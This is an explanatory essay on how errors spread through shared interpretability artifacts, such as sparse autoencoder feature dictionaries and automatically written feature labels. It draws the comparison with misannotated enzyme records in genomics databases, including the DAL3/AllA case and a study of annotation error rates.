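# How errors spread through shared interpretability artifacts, and what misannotation in genomics shows about them

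## Feature dictionaries, genome databases and how their labels are made

Interpretability research studies how an AI model gets from its input to its output by examining the numbers inside it. Much of this work depends on shared artifacts: dictionaries, labels, datasets and scoring code that one group publishes and others build on. A researcher who wonders whether a language model represents fraud internally can download a feature dictionary that Google trained, look up the labels on a public website and test them with a program from a third organisation. This saves months of work and a great deal of computing, but a mistake in any of these parts can end up in the results of people who did not make it.

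Genomics has worked this way for much longer. Biologists have relied on public databases of gene and protein sequences for over thirty years (Goudey, Geard and colleagues, *Propagation, detection and correction of errors using the sequence database network*, 2022). A typical entry carries an annotation, a short statement of what the gene or protein does, and software now produces nearly all of these. Some annotations state the wrong function. Biologists call these misannotations and have spent decades studying how they arise, how long they last and how to remove them.

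Genome databases and feature dictionaries get their labels in different ways. Software that annotates a new enzyme (a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction) usually copies the annotation of a similar enzyme already in a database, so a wrong annotation can be passed on to other enzymes. Software that labels a feature usually writes a new label from texts on which the feature is active, without consulting the labels of other features. Errors therefore don't ordinarily spread from one feature label to another, and when many labels share an error, the first possible cause to check is a tool that made them all.

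### What a sparse autoencoder computes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. Each layer computes a new list from the previous one, and these lists are called the model's activations. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, each list has 2,304 entries.

Most entries do not stand for a single concept, and one entry may be high for several unrelated kinds of text. The usual explanation is superposition. The model has more concepts to represent than it has entries, so it spreads each concept over many entries, and each concept then corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. Researchers cannot read these directions off the model, but they can estimate them with a sparse autoencoder (SAE).

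It is a small network that researchers train separately, on activations collected from the language model. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, write its two steps like this:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x}(f) = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here x is one activation, a list of n numbers. The encoder multiplies x by a matrix, adds a constant and applies the function σ, which sets low values to zero. The result, f(x), is a list of M numbers, where M is much larger than n and nearly all the numbers are zero. Each position in f(x) belongs to one feature, and the number there is how strongly that feature is active. The decoder matrix has one column per feature, and each column is a direction with n entries. The decoder approximates x by multiplying each active feature's column by the feature's strength and adding up the results.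 The full set of columns is the feature dictionary. One widely used dictionary for Gemma 2 2B has about 16,000 columns, roughly seven times the number of entries in the activation.

Training applies two competing penalties, one for the squared distance between x and its reconstruction and one that depends on how many features are active. With no limit on active features, the network could easily reconstruct x well, but the reconstruction would explain little. McDougall and colleagues trained dictionaries with targets ranging from 10 to 150 active features per token.

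Neither penalty takes meaning into account. Training produces thousands of numbered directions, and what they respond to has to be worked out separately. McDougall and colleagues call the directions "latents" to distinguish them from the concepts the model may really use. The more common word, "feature", blurs that distinction, and a confidently worded English label blurs it further.

### From a numbered direction to a public label

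Labelling starts with a large sample of text. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, ran language models over 10 million tokens and recorded where each feature was active and how strongly. For each feature, they drew 40 excerpts of 32 tokens, marked the tokens on which it was active, listed the activation strengths, and asked another language model, Llama 3.1 70B, for a short description of the pattern. In one of their examples, a feature active on the words "tight end", a position in American football, received a label about player positions, the tight end in particular. A million labels made this way would have cost about 200 dollars at the time.

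Several choices affect a label but cannot be seen in its wording. One is the text sample. In a dictionary of 131,000 features for the larger model Gemma 2 9B, Paulo and colleagues found that 15 percent of features, on average per layer, were never active in the 10 million tokens, which left the labelling model with nothing to describe. When they switched to a text collection closer to the dictionary's own training data, the share fell to 1 percent. Another choice is the selection of excerpts. Using only those with the strongest activations tends to produce clear labels that miss the feature's weaker and more varied uses, while spreading the selection evenly over all strengths can produce labels too vague to be useful. EleutherAI, the research group behind this work, gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", for which the label "the word stop" is too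 broad and "stop after don't" is too narrow.

The label then gets an explanation score, which measures how well it predicts where its feature is active. In detection, a language model is given the label and several excerpts and identifies the excerpts where the feature should be active. In fuzzing, some tokens in each excerpt are marked, and the model identifies the excerpts where the right tokens are marked. In simulation, the model predicts the feature's strength at every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real strengths.

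Simulation is the oldest and most expensive of the three scoring methods. In July 2024, EleutherAI estimated that scoring a million features with Claude 3.5 Sonnet would cost $96,000 by simulation and $2,540 by detection or fuzzing. The cheaper methods made it practical to score whole dictionaries, though random contrast texts are a weak test of whether a label is too broad.

The label then goes on a web page. On the public site Neuronpedia, feature 25956 of one dictionary for Pythia-70M, a very small research model, has a label about funding and support for a research initiative. Beneath it, Neuronpedia names the labelling method and the labelling model (GPT-4o mini) and notes that a bot started the job. That is more information about an annotation than many gene records include. But readers have to look up the method to learn what evidence the label rests on, because the site hosts labels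 from several methods that use different evidence. For example, Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits* gives the labelling model 24 tokens around each of the feature's strongest activations, and the ten tokens that the feature most promotes in the output of the model being studied. A label made that way partly describes the feature's effect on the output, which the 40 excerpts used by Paulo and colleagues do not cover.

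### Who supplies the parts

Neuronpedia began in the summer of 2023 as a reference site for the neurons of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. For a while it was a game, and its founder, Lin, reports in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (2025) that players submitted more than 10,000 labels, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's. Lin dropped the game in early 2024 to serve researchers more broadly, and machines have since produced most of the labels. By March 2025 the site had over 50 million labels across 11 models. In the autumn of 2026 it listed 40 models and more than five terabytes of activations, labels and metadata, with releases from Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and many smaller groups.

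Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2, released in December 2025, is the largest single contribution. It is a set of dictionaries and related tools for the open Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Every layer of every model has dictionaries of about 16,000 and 256,000 features, and four layers per model also have one of about a million. *Gemma Scope 2* (Google DeepMind, 2025) reports that about 110 petabytes of data were stored in the process. Hardly any university group could repeat that, so most users will take the dictionaries as they are. The suite accounts for more than 64 million features on Neuronpedia, according to *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026).

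McDougall and colleagues also reused dictionaries within the suite. They took the finished dictionaries for Gemma's base models and trained them further on chat data to make the dictionaries for the corresponding chat versions. This is faster than training from scratch and makes the two versions easier to compare, but a flaw in a base dictionary can carry over to its chat counterpart if the further training does not remove it.

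Many people use the SAELens library to train dictionaries or load published ones. A user names a release and a dictionary, and the library fetches the weights and sets them up, as Decode Research's *SAELens* documents. DepScope's package index page *sae-lens* recorded about 18,000 downloads a week in May 2026, probably including many automatic installations. Neuronpedia relies heavily on SAELens, and Decode Research maintains both. Google's download page for one of the Gemma Scope 2 sets, *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, gives instructions for loading it through SAELens. A bug in the loading code could therefore spoil results even when the dictionary itself has nothing wrong with it.

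The fourth supplier is delphi, software that grew out of the work of Paulo and colleagues. It handles every step from storing activations to scoring labels. Users can change nearly every setting, but delphi comes with defaults. In the standard example in EleutherAI's *Automated Interpretability*, it collects activations over 10 million tokens of a default dataset, writes labels with a compressed version of Llama 3.1 70B and scores them by detection. Users who keep those settings all get labels from the same model.

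### Sequence records and copied annotations

A sequence record contains the sequence itself, which is the order of the chemical units along a stretch of DNA or a protein, and metadata, which covers the organism, the date of the record and the annotations of function. The main databases each started with a few hundred short sequences, and expert annotators went through them by hand. By 2022, according to Goudey and colleagues, GenBank, the American public archive of DNA sequences, held more than 2.5 billion sequences from 504,000 named species. No team of experts can read that many, so software took over annotation.

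An annotation pipeline labels a new genome mainly by resemblance. It looks for stretches of DNA that probably encode proteins by comparing them with known proteins or with statistical profiles of protein families. If it finds a good match, it copies the known protein's description and function codes to the new protein, which is called annotation transfer. If it finds none, it predicts genes from the DNA alone.

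This approach is reasonable because proteins with similar sequences usually have a common ancestor and often still do the same job. But the inference gets weaker as the sequences diverge, and no single similarity cut-off works for every pipeline and species. Goudey and colleagues cite a benchmark in which the best prediction methods scored between 0.44 and 0.71, depending on the species, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Many pipelines calculate a confidence score for an annotation, but databases rarely store it, so later pipelines can't distinguish an uncertain prediction from a laboratory result.

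For enzymes, the function code is usually an EC number, named after the Enzyme Commission, which set up the scheme. It has four parts, from general to specific. In EC 1.1.1.1, the code for alcohol dehydrogenase, the first 1 stands for the class of enzymes that carry out oxidation and reduction. The second narrows this to enzymes that act on the chemical group that makes a molecule an alcohol. The third specifies the helper molecule that takes up the electrons, and the fourth is a serial number for the individual reaction. An annotator who knows only the general type of reaction can write EC 1.1.1.-, with a dash for the unknown part. Because the code describes the reaction rather than the protein, unrelated proteins that catalyze the same reaction share a number.

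Errors in EC numbers can be counted because a laboratory can usually test whether an enzyme catalyses the reaction its number specifies. Errors in feature labels are harder to count because the labels are free text. For example, whether "American football positions" is the right label for a feature that responds mostly to "tight end" is partly subjective.

### Archives and curated collections

Sequence databases differ in how much anyone checks their entries. GenBank is an archive of sequences with annotations supplied by submitters, whose pipelines vary widely in accuracy. It keeps duplicates and leaves corrections to the submitters. TrEMBL is the large, automatic section of UniProt, the main protein database. Software derives its entries from GenBank and other sources, so it is not strictly an archive, but no curator reviews those entries either.

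Swiss-Prot, UniProt's other section, is far smaller. Its curators check entries against experiments and the published literature and merge duplicates. RefSeq, an American collection, is curated in a weaker sense. It selects good-quality sequences from the archives, combines redundant ones and annotates them again with its own consistent pipelines, and its staff can update a record when they find an error. Hand-checking also has limits, and Goudey and colleagues point to strong disagreement between expert annotators over the function of the same protein.

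Records move between all these collections. When a laboratory submits a bacterial genome to GenBank, each protein-coding stretch gets a protein record with the submitter's annotation. TrEMBL derives entries from the same genome. RefSeq may also pick up the genome and annotate it again, which creates more protein records. Some of the proteins may later help to define a protein family, and pipelines use that family's profile to annotate the next genome. One gene can therefore have several records that describe its function differently, and any of them can become the source for someone else's annotation.

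Neuronpedia is closer to GenBank than to Swiss-Prot, because it takes in releases from many groups and software writes most of its labels. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that labels on the site "vary substantially in reliability" and filtered them before using them to train a labelling model. Feature labels are usually made from scratch, but a model trained on existing labels can repeat their mistakes.

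### Where errors begin and how they multiply

Goudey and colleagues sort database errors by origin. Some errors start in the record that contains them, in either the sequence or the metadata. Others are errors of propagation, which come from reusing one record's content in another. The table pairs their categories with rough counterparts in interpretability and adds common-cause error, which they do not list.

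| Error | In a sequence database | Counterpart in interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence error | Misread DNA, wrongly joined fragments, or contamination with DNA from another organism | A fault in the dictionary itself, for example from a bug in the training code |
| Metadata error | Wrong function, wrong species, wrong start or end of a gene, misspelt name | A label that misdescribes the texts, or a text filed under the wrong category |
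| Overprediction | An annotation carried over to a sequence too unlike its source | A label more specific than its excerpts support |
| Error propagation | A wrong annotation copied into new records | Wrong labels used to train a labelling model, or mislabelled texts reused in a new dataset |
| Staleness | A copy left unchanged after a change in its source | A dataset or web page that still holds the old version of a corrected artifact |
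| Common-cause error | One pipeline makes the same mistake in many unrelated records | One labelling model or piece of code makes the same mistake across many dictionaries |

Some of these errors do no harm. In the autumn of 2026, Neuronpedia's list of models showed Google's Gemma-4-E4B under the display name of a different model, Gemma-4-E2B, but anyone who opened the entry could work out what had happened.

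An example shows how the propagation errors differ. Suppose a laboratory has shown that protein A is an alcohol dehydrogenase, EC 1.1.1.1. A pipeline finds a distant relative, B, and gives it the same code, although B acts on a different alcohol. This is overprediction, because A's label was correct but its similarity to B supported only the broader code EC 1.1.1.-. The pipeline later propagates the error by copying B's code to C and D. The copies look well supported by the usual test because C and D are almost identical to B. A curator then tests B and corrects its record, but nobody tells the keepers of the C and D records, which become stale.

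Goudey and colleagues believe that errors of propagation do far more damage than errors at the origin, because one mistake can keep affecting new records for years. This is their judgement rather than a measured result, but the example shows why it is plausible. Such errors are also hard to undo, because correcting C and D requires knowing that they came from B, and many records do not name their source.

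Common-cause error needs a different remedy. Suppose the pipeline's similarity threshold is too loose, and it repeats the mistake it made with B in a thousand genomes. Tracing the wrong records back to their sources will not connect them, because none was copied from another. Unless the records include the version of the pipeline that produced them, they look like a thousand independent findings that agree. If the version is included, a maintainer can fix the threshold, find everything the faulty version produced and redo those annotations.

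Feature labels are more exposed to errors from shared tools than to copied errors, because a handful of programs and labelling models produce so many of them. If Llama 3.1 70B, delphi's default labelling model, tends to miss some kind of pattern, labels from two groups that both kept the default will miss it too, and their agreement is no evidence that the labels are right. Rerunning the labelling with a different model is a fairly cheap way to check for this. It doesn't address a fault in the underlying dictionary, because every labelling model would be describing the same faulty features.

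## An enzyme recorded under the wrong reaction for twenty years

Researchers need a database that keeps its old entries to trace an error from its first record to its latest copies. In *Ureidoglycolate hydrolase, amidohydrolase, lyase*, Percudani, Carnevali and Puggioni (2013) used UniProt's archive to trace one wrong EC number to a single October 1993 entry in Swiss-Prot, UniProt's curated section. Software copied the error to thousands of related genes, researchers repeated it in papers, and curators later used one of those papers as evidence for it. Most databases still had the error in 2013.

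### Two reactions and one name

Baker's yeast can live on allantoin, a nitrogen-rich compound that forms when cells break down purines, which are components of DNA. Yeast breaks down allantoin in several steps, one of which produces the small molecule ureidoglycolate. Two enzymes can release the nitrogen in this molecule. The one in yeast and some bacteria splits ureidoglycolate into glyoxylate and urea, while the one in plants breaks it down further, into glyoxylate, carbon dioxide and ammonia.

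| | Urea-releasing enzyme | Ammonia-releasing enzyme |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction | ureidoglycolate → glyoxylate + urea | ureidoglycolate + water → glyoxylate + carbon dioxide + 2 ammonia |
| First found in | Bacteria, later fungi | Soybean |
| Genes | *DAL3* in yeast, *allA* in *E. coli* | *UAH* in thale cress |
| EC number in 1993 | 4.3.2.3 | 3.5.3.19 |
| Official name in 1993 | ureidoglycolate lyase | ureidoglycolate hydrolase |

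Yoo, Genbauffe and Cooper identified the yeast gene in 1985 and called its enzyme ureidoglycolate hydrolase. A hydrolase breaks a chemical bond by adding water. The name was reasonable at the time, because biochemists already used it for the urea-releasing enzyme and nobody had yet discovered the ammonia-releasing one. The official name for the urea-releasing enzyme calls it a lyase, which breaks a bond without adding water, but as late as 2013 nobody had proved that the reaction works that way.

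In 1988, Winkler, Blevins and Randall described the ammonia-releasing activity in soybean extracts and called the enzyme ureidoglycolate amidohydrolase. The Enzyme Commission added it to the official list in 1992 as ureidoglycolate hydrolase, a name yeast researchers had been using for the other enzyme. The Commission also placed it in an unsuitable subclass, EC 3.5.3, though the reaction fits better in 3.5.1.

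A year later, a Swiss-Prot curator prepared the DAL3 entry for release 27 from Yoo and Cooper's 1991 paper on the gene's sequence, *The ureidoglycollate hydrolase (DAL3) gene in Saccharomyces cerevisiae*. The paper named the enzyme but gave neither its reaction nor an EC number. The curator apparently matched the name to the official enzyme list, which the international biochemistry union (IUBMB) publishes, and entered EC 3.5.3.19 and the release of ammonia. The list had included the correct number, for the enzyme that releases urea, since 1972 (IUBMB, *EC 4.3.2.3*). PubMed, the American index of biomedical literature, files the 1991 paper under "ureidoglycollate lyase", so at least one other reader identified the right enzyme.

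### From the databases into papers and back

Annotation transfer then copied the wrong reaction to thousands of genes that resemble *DAL3*. Most enzymes have no experimental result that could contradict a copied label. *Biological databases in the age of generative artificial intelligence* (Pop, Attwood and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2017 count in which only about 7,000 of 214,000 UniProt proteins with a unique EC number had experimental evidence for that number.

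More surprisingly, the error also got into papers by people who studied the enzyme directly. In 1999, Cusa and colleagues found a gene in *E. coli* that resembled *DAL3* and named it *allA*. When they deleted it, the bacteria could no longer process ureidoglycolate. But their assay measured glyoxylate, which both reactions produce, so it couldn't distinguish between them. Their pathway diagram showed the reaction that produces urea, yet they called the enzyme ureidoglycolate hydrolase, after the yeast enzyme, and did not give an EC number. Swiss-Prot's entry for the AllA protein in release 40, from October 2000, had EC 3.5.3.19, the number for the reaction that their diagram did not show.

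Explanation scores for feature labels can fail in the same way as that assay. If every test excerpt fits both a broad label and a narrow one, the two labels score equally well, and nobody can tell from the scores which is right.

In 2005, Raymond, Tocilj and colleagues published the three-dimensional structure of AllA in *Crystal structure of ureidoglycolate hydrolase (AllA) from Escherichia coli O157:H7*. A structure shows where an enzyme's atoms are, but not by itself what the enzyme produces. They gave the reaction products listed in databases at the time, which were glyoxylate, two molecules of ammonia and one of carbon dioxide. Curators later used this paper as a basis for assigning both AllA and DAL3 to EC 3.5.3.19.

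A biologist who looked up AllA after that could find an EC number, a yeast relative with the same number and a published structure with a matching reaction. As far as Percudani and colleagues could establish, the reaction in all three came from the 1993 entry, so the three did not confirm one another. Publication in a journal article about AllA also made the reaction look like a finding, whereas a careful reader who saw it in a database might have suspected that someone had copied it from a similar enzyme.

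### The test with urease

An experiment can settle the question only if it measures a product that one reaction makes and the other does not. Werner, Romeis and Witte did this in 2010 and found that AllA releases urea. They used a discontinuous assay, in which the experimenter takes samples and analyses them separately. Percudani and colleagues checked the result with an assay that follows the reaction as it happens.

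They measured ammonia with glutamate dehydrogenase, an enzyme that consumes ammonia along with a light-absorbing compound called NADH. The fall in light absorption shows how much ammonia has formed. Because ureidoglycolate is unstable, they made it in the reaction mixture from allantoate. When they added purified AllA, no ammonia appeared. They then added urease, which splits urea into ammonia and carbon dioxide, and got two molecules of ammonia for each molecule of ureidoglycolate. They got the same amount when urease was in the mixture from the start. AllA had therefore made urea, which the urease split to release the ammonia.

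They also treated AllA with EDTA, a chemical that binds metals. The enzyme stopped working, and of the metals they tried, only nickel restored its activity. Urease depends on nickel too, while other enzymes in the same pathway need zinc or manganese.

The experiment tested AllA, not DAL3. Percudani and colleagues extended the result to the yeast enzyme because related enzymes usually keep the same mechanism, which is the kind of inference that had spread the error. The inference is safer here because biochemists had described the urea-releasing activity in yeast in the 1960s, long before anyone had the gene.

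### A study of fungal disease

The difference between urea and ammonia matters in medicine. The fungus *Coccidioides posadasii* causes a life-threatening lung disease, and ammonia may help it do so by making the surrounding tissue alkaline. The fungus has urease and a relative of DAL3 called Ugh. In a 2013 study, researchers deleted the gene for Ugh, both alone and together with the gene for urease. *Coccidioides Species* (2022), a review of basic research on these fungi, reports that the double mutant made less ammonia than either single mutant and was much less harmful to mice.

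The researchers interpreted these results assuming that Ugh releases ammonia itself, as EC 3.5.3.19 implies. Percudani and colleagues expect it to release urea, which urease then turns into ammonia. That would make Ugh and urease consecutive steps in one route rather than separate sources of ammonia. Ureidoglycolate also breaks down slowly on its own into glyoxylate and urea, which may explain why strains without Ugh still produced ammonia, but later.

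The effect on the mice does not depend on which reaction Ugh catalyzes. But the new interpretation does not explain why the double mutant, which lacks both urease and Ugh, made even less ammonia than the mutant lacking only urease. If Ugh only supplies urea for urease, losing it should not reduce ammonia further once urease is gone. Percudani and colleagues inferred the fungal enzyme's reaction from its relatives, so a direct test of Ugh would be the obvious next step.

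### How the curators went wrong

The original mistake came from a human curator, not a pipeline, at a database with unusually high standards. Percudani and colleagues compare it to the errors of medieval scribes, which scholars of old manuscripts have long classified.

The 1991 sequence paper did not state the reaction. The curator could have left it blank but guessed, as a scribe might at an illegible passage. The name "ureidoglycolate hydrolase" had two meanings, and the curator used the Enzyme Commission's instead of the yeast researchers'. Scribes made a similar mistake when the same word occurred twice on a page and they resumed copying from the wrong occurrence.

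The AllA entry from 2000 fits a different habit of scribes, who sometimes wrote what they expected to read once they knew a text well. The curator correctly copied unusual details from the source, such as that glyoxylate switches the gene on, but recorded a different reaction. Percudani and colleagues think the curator probably expected this reaction because of the existing DAL3 entry. They inferred this from old entries and papers, so it remains a reconstruction of what the curators were thinking.

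Percudani and colleagues searched ENZYME, a database of enzyme names, and found 345 names that belonged to more than one EC number. Most are fairly harmless because the numbers differ only in the last digit and the enzymes do essentially the same thing. In 106 cases, the numbers differed within the first three digits. In 26 of those, including ureidoglycolate hydrolase, they differed in the first digit, so one name covered substantially different reactions.

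Feature labels have no such codes, so nobody could run the same search on them. To find out whether two features with the same label respond to different texts, a reader would have to compare the texts.

### Why correct papers did not correct the databases

By 2013, four papers had described these enzymes as releasing urea, and Werner, Romeis and Witte had shown it by experiment. Yet the error had remained in the database through about 90 releases. One likely reason, Percudani and colleagues suggest, is that nobody had submitted a sequence record with the correct EC number and an experiment to support it.

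In at least one database, curators added the correct function but left the wrong one next to it. EcoliWiki's *allA:Gene Product(s)* preserves annotations from around 2010, taken from another *E. coli* database. Two cite laboratory work and give the urea-releasing function, while three others, all made by software, give the ammonia-releasing one.

The agreement between the three automatic annotations is weak evidence that they are correct. One was a direct translation of the EC number AllA already had. Another came from a rule in HAMAP (2005), a collection of rules for annotating families of microbial proteins, and the rule's template today is AllA's own UniProt entry. If that was already the case in 2010, the rule was assigning AllA the function already recorded in its own entry. One of the two correct annotations also has weaker support than it appears to. It cites the 1999 *E. coli* paper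 as a direct test of urea release, but that paper's assay could not distinguish the two reactions.

Most databases also had another protein under the correct number, which may have made the gap harder to notice. In *Catalysis, stereochemistry, and inhibition of ureidoglycolate lyase* (2003), J. K. McIninch, J. D. McIninch and May proposed a sequence for the urea-releasing enzyme. It came from the bacterium *Burkholderia cenocepacia* and is unrelated to DAL3. Percudani and colleagues doubt that the protein does this job in the cell. Its known relatives work in a different pathway, and its gene never occurs among the genes for purine breakdown. The same bacterium also has a gene of the DAL3 type, next to the gene for the enzyme that makes ureidoglycolate.

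Percudani and colleagues therefore tried to correct the databases directly. They sent GenBank a Third Party Annotation, a record in which researchers annotate a sequence someone else deposited, with their AllA experiment as evidence. They reported the correct number to UniProt through the feedback form on AllA's page, and they planned to email the curators of the other databases they had checked. Of the seven databases they compared, only MetaCyc, which covers metabolic pathways, had all the assignments right.

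### The records since 2013

The official list changed almost at once. According to IUBMB's *EC 3.5.3.19*, the number was deleted in 2013. Its replacement, IUBMB's *EC 3.5.1.116*, lists the enzyme as ureidoglycolate amidohydrolase, with a warning not to confuse it with the lyase. Percudani and colleagues had recommended this name and subclass, although the entry cites Werner, Romeis and Witte instead. In 2014 the Enzyme Commission also revised the entry for the urea-releasing enzyme, which still lists "ureidoglycolate hydrolase" as an alternative name but now marks it "misleading".

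UniProt has also renamed both proteins "ureidoglycolate lyase". The new name appears for AllA on SWISS-MODEL's structure page, *P77731 (ALLA_ECOLI) Escherichia coli (strain K12)*, which uses UniProt's name, and for DAL3 in the Protein Ontology entry *ureidoglycolate lyase (yeast)*. The HAMAP rule that used to spread the wrong function now gives EC 4.3.2.3, with urea as a product and nickel as a cofactor. The rule was last revised on 2 September 2024, so the correction came between 2013 and that date.

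A rule of this kind can spread a correction as efficiently as it spread the error. In Proteopedia, an encyclopedia of protein structures, the entry for a *Pseudomonas* protein now lists the urea-releasing function "by similarity" and cites the same HAMAP rule as its source. Nobody had to find and edit that protein's annotation separately.

BRENDA, a database of enzyme properties, has also moved AllA and DAL3 to EC 4.3.2.3, but its summary of the 2013 paper contains new mistakes. It lists yeast DAL3 as dependent on nickel and completely inhibited by EDTA, but Percudani and colleagues had done those experiments only on the *E. coli* enzyme. It also lists a loss of activity after deletion of *DAL3* in yeast. The paper describes that result for *allA* in *E. coli*, in a sentence that mentions *DAL3* just before the words "this gene". All this may well be true of yeast, but a reader of BRENDA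 would think it had been shown by experiments in yeast.

The EC number has been corrected, but the confusing name is still in use. SGD's *DAL3 / YIR032C Overview*, from the main yeast genome database, describes the enzyme as a lyase and includes a warning about the similarly named plant enzyme. Yet SGD's *DAL3 / YIR032C Sequence* still lists the protein as "ureidoglycolate hydrolase", next to the correct EC number. A program that matched proteins by name could repeat the mistake of 1993. The Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary for gene functions, now has a comment about the confusion on its term for the urea-releasing activity, with an instruction for curators to go by the reaction, not the name. The comment, which Planteome reproduces, cites the 2013 paper but still uses the plant enzyme's deleted number, EC 3.5.3.19.

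Some databases that made their own copies still contain the old information. YMDB's *(S)-Ureidoglycolic acid* (2011), from a database of small molecules in yeast, gives DAL3 the old EC number and the ammonia-releasing reaction, although the introduction on the same page correctly states that yeast breaks allantoin down to urea, carbon dioxide and glyoxylate. Someone updated the page in September 2016, but its DAL3 record dates from May 2011. ECMDB's *Ureidoglycolate hydrolase*, from a similar database for *E. coli*, has the old name for AllA and links it to both ammonia and urea. A research group that works from an old download of feature labels likewise risks using labels that have since been corrected.

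The structure archive also uses the old name. RCSB PDB's *Crystal Structure of Ureidoglycolate Hydrolase (AllA) from Escherichia coli O157:H7* (2005) has gone through four revisions, the latest in November 2024, and kept its original title. Keeping it is defensible for an archive, since the title matches the published paper, but anyone who searches by name will still find the structure under the wrong enzyme.

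Newer papers describe the reaction differently depending on the organism they cover. *Oxamic transcarbamylase of Escherichia coli is encoded by the three genes allFGH* (2024) describes AllA as releasing urea, which is a waste product for *E. coli* because the bacterium has no urease. The 2022 review of *Coccidioides*, published nine years after the correction, still describes Ugh as releasing carbon dioxide and ammonia.

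## How many enzyme labels are wrong, and why the share grows

Percudani and colleagues found the DAL3 error because they knew one pathway very well. Measuring how common such errors are requires checking thousands of annotations, and most enzymes have no experimental results to check against. The first studies compared the annotations that different groups had given to the same small genome. Where two groups disagreed, at least one had to be wrong, which put the error rate at 8 percent or more. But the comparison can't detect mistakes that groups share because they copied from the same databases.

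In *Annotation Error in Public Databases* (2009), Schnoes, Brown and colleagues reviewed those early estimates and then used a different method. They took enzymes that biochemists already understood well, collected the database records that listed those enzymes' functions, and checked every record.

### Thirty-seven families with known functions

The enzymes belonged to 37 families from six superfamilies in the Structure-Function Linkage Database, a hand-curated collection. All members of a family carry out the same reaction in the same way. A superfamily is a group of related families whose members have a common ancestor and share part of their chemistry but can carry out different reactions. For every family, experiments had identified the amino acids that the reaction depends on.

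In February 2006, Schnoes and colleagues downloaded four databases and searched them for the names of the 37 functions. Two of the databases, TrEMBL and GenBank's NR protein collection, consisted mostly of automatic annotations. The others were KEGG, a database of metabolic pathways, and the curated Swiss-Prot. After removing fragments and vague annotations, they had 7,255 sequences.

To test these, they used statistical profiles called hidden Markov models. A profile records which amino acids tend to occur at each position in a group of related proteins, and a new sequence gets a score for how well it fits. They put each sequence through four tests in order and counted its annotation as a misannotation if it failed any of them.

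| Test | The sequence fails if it | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Superfamily | does not fit the superfamily's profile | A soybean protein with the label glyoxalase I, which experiments had shown to be a different enzyme, a glutathione transferase |
| 2. Family | fits the superfamily but not the family in its label | A "mandelate racemase" that fits the profile of another family, the fuconate dehydratases |
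| 3. Key amino acids | lacks an amino acid that the reaction needs | An "o-succinylbenzoate synthase" with histidine in place of an essential lysine |
| 4. Score | fits the family's profile too weakly | A "galactonate dehydratase" with a score of 126.6, when the weakest known member of the family scores 843.6 |

The results of the four tests agreed well with experiments. Schnoes and colleagues searched the literature for findings that contradicted them and found only six among the 1,155 sequences that had failed the tests. Other laboratories later worked out the functions of 27 more enzymes, and a blind comparison showed that the tests had classified 26 of them correctly.

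### Error rates in the four databases

The study reports average error rates for each superfamily, not an overall rate for any database. In the three databases that rely on automatic annotation, these averages ranged from a few percent to more than 60 percent. The haloacid dehalogenase superfamily had the highest averages. The table shows the averages for three of the other superfamilies.

| Superfamily | GenBank NR | TrEMBL | KEGG |
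|---|---|---|---|
| Enolase | 24% | 22% | 22% |
| Crotonase | 12% | 32% | 46% |
| Terpene cyclase | 5% | 8% | 3% |

Swiss-Prot did much better. Its average error rate was at or near zero in four of the six superfamilies and 4 percent for the terpene cyclases, although a few families had quite high rates. The soybean protein in the first table had the same wrong label in Swiss-Prot, so the curators missed at least one error besides DAL3.

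For most families, NR, TrEMBL and KEGG had similar error rates. Schnoes and colleagues were not surprised, because many of the sequences in these databases are identical and have identical annotations. Agreement among the three databases therefore provides little additional evidence.

Differences between families were far larger. In NR, 90 percent of the sequences labeled mandelate racemase were misannotated, but none of those labeled fuconate dehydratase were, even though the two families belong to the same superfamily. In 10 of the 37 families, the error rate was above 80 percent in at least one database. Only single families had rates that high. The highest superfamily average was about 63 percent, although Pop and colleagues later cited the study as showing up to 80 percent misannotation in some superfamilies.

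Schnoes and colleagues found no correlation between a family's error rate and its size, the size of its superfamily, or the diversity of its sequences. So there is no obvious way to guess the rate for a family that nobody has checked.

### Labels more specific than the evidence

In NR, 85 percent of the misannotations were overpredictions, the failures on the second and fourth tests. The false mandelate racemase is typical. It belongs to the enolase superfamily, and an annotation that named only the superfamily would have been correct. It also has all the amino acids needed for a different reaction in that superfamily. Eleven other NR sequences closely resemble it and are also labeled "mandelate racemase", probably because software copied the label from one to another.

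Software can also turn a general description into a specific one by dropping a word. Pfam, a database of protein domains (sections that recur in many different proteins), has two domains with "mandelate racemase/muconate lactonizing enzyme" in their names, and enzymes with many different functions contain them. Some records in NR, TrEMBL and KEGG used the phrase as an annotation without the word "domain" or any mention of Pfam, which makes it look as though the protein carries out both reactions, though no enzyme in the superfamily does. Schnoes and colleagues left these records out of their error rates because the four tests could not classify them.

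They recommend naming only the superfamily when the evidence doesn't support a more specific label. Many proteins would then lose a specific label, including some whose label happened to be right, and biologists who want a first guess at what a new genome can do might prefer an uncertain specific label. Feature labels involve the same choice. Scoring them on texts that activate similar features would be comparable to the second test.

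### More errors among newer records

Schnoes and colleagues also sorted the NR sequences by the year they were first submitted. Almost none of the 1993 submissions had wrong labels, but about 40 percent of those from 2005 did. The database grew enormously in those years, and the share of errors rose along with their number.

Older records had more time to be corrected before 2006, which could make the early years look better than they were. This probably explains little of the rise, because corrections were rare. Some time after the download, Schnoes and colleagues rechecked a random 111 of the 1,112 misannotated NR sequences and found that 96 percent still had the same annotation. Three had been corrected, and one no longer had any functional annotation. NR is an archive, and submitters are responsible for annotating their own sequences.

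The researchers suspect that copying was a main cause of the rise. To look for signs of it, they linked similar sequences in a network and tracked its growth year by year. Single proteins with an early wrong label often later gained similar neighbours with the same wrong label, as would be expected if errors were copied. But the same clusters would form if one pipeline had made the same mistake on each sequence separately, and NR's records do not contain enough information to tell which happened.

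### How the families and cut-offs affect the figures

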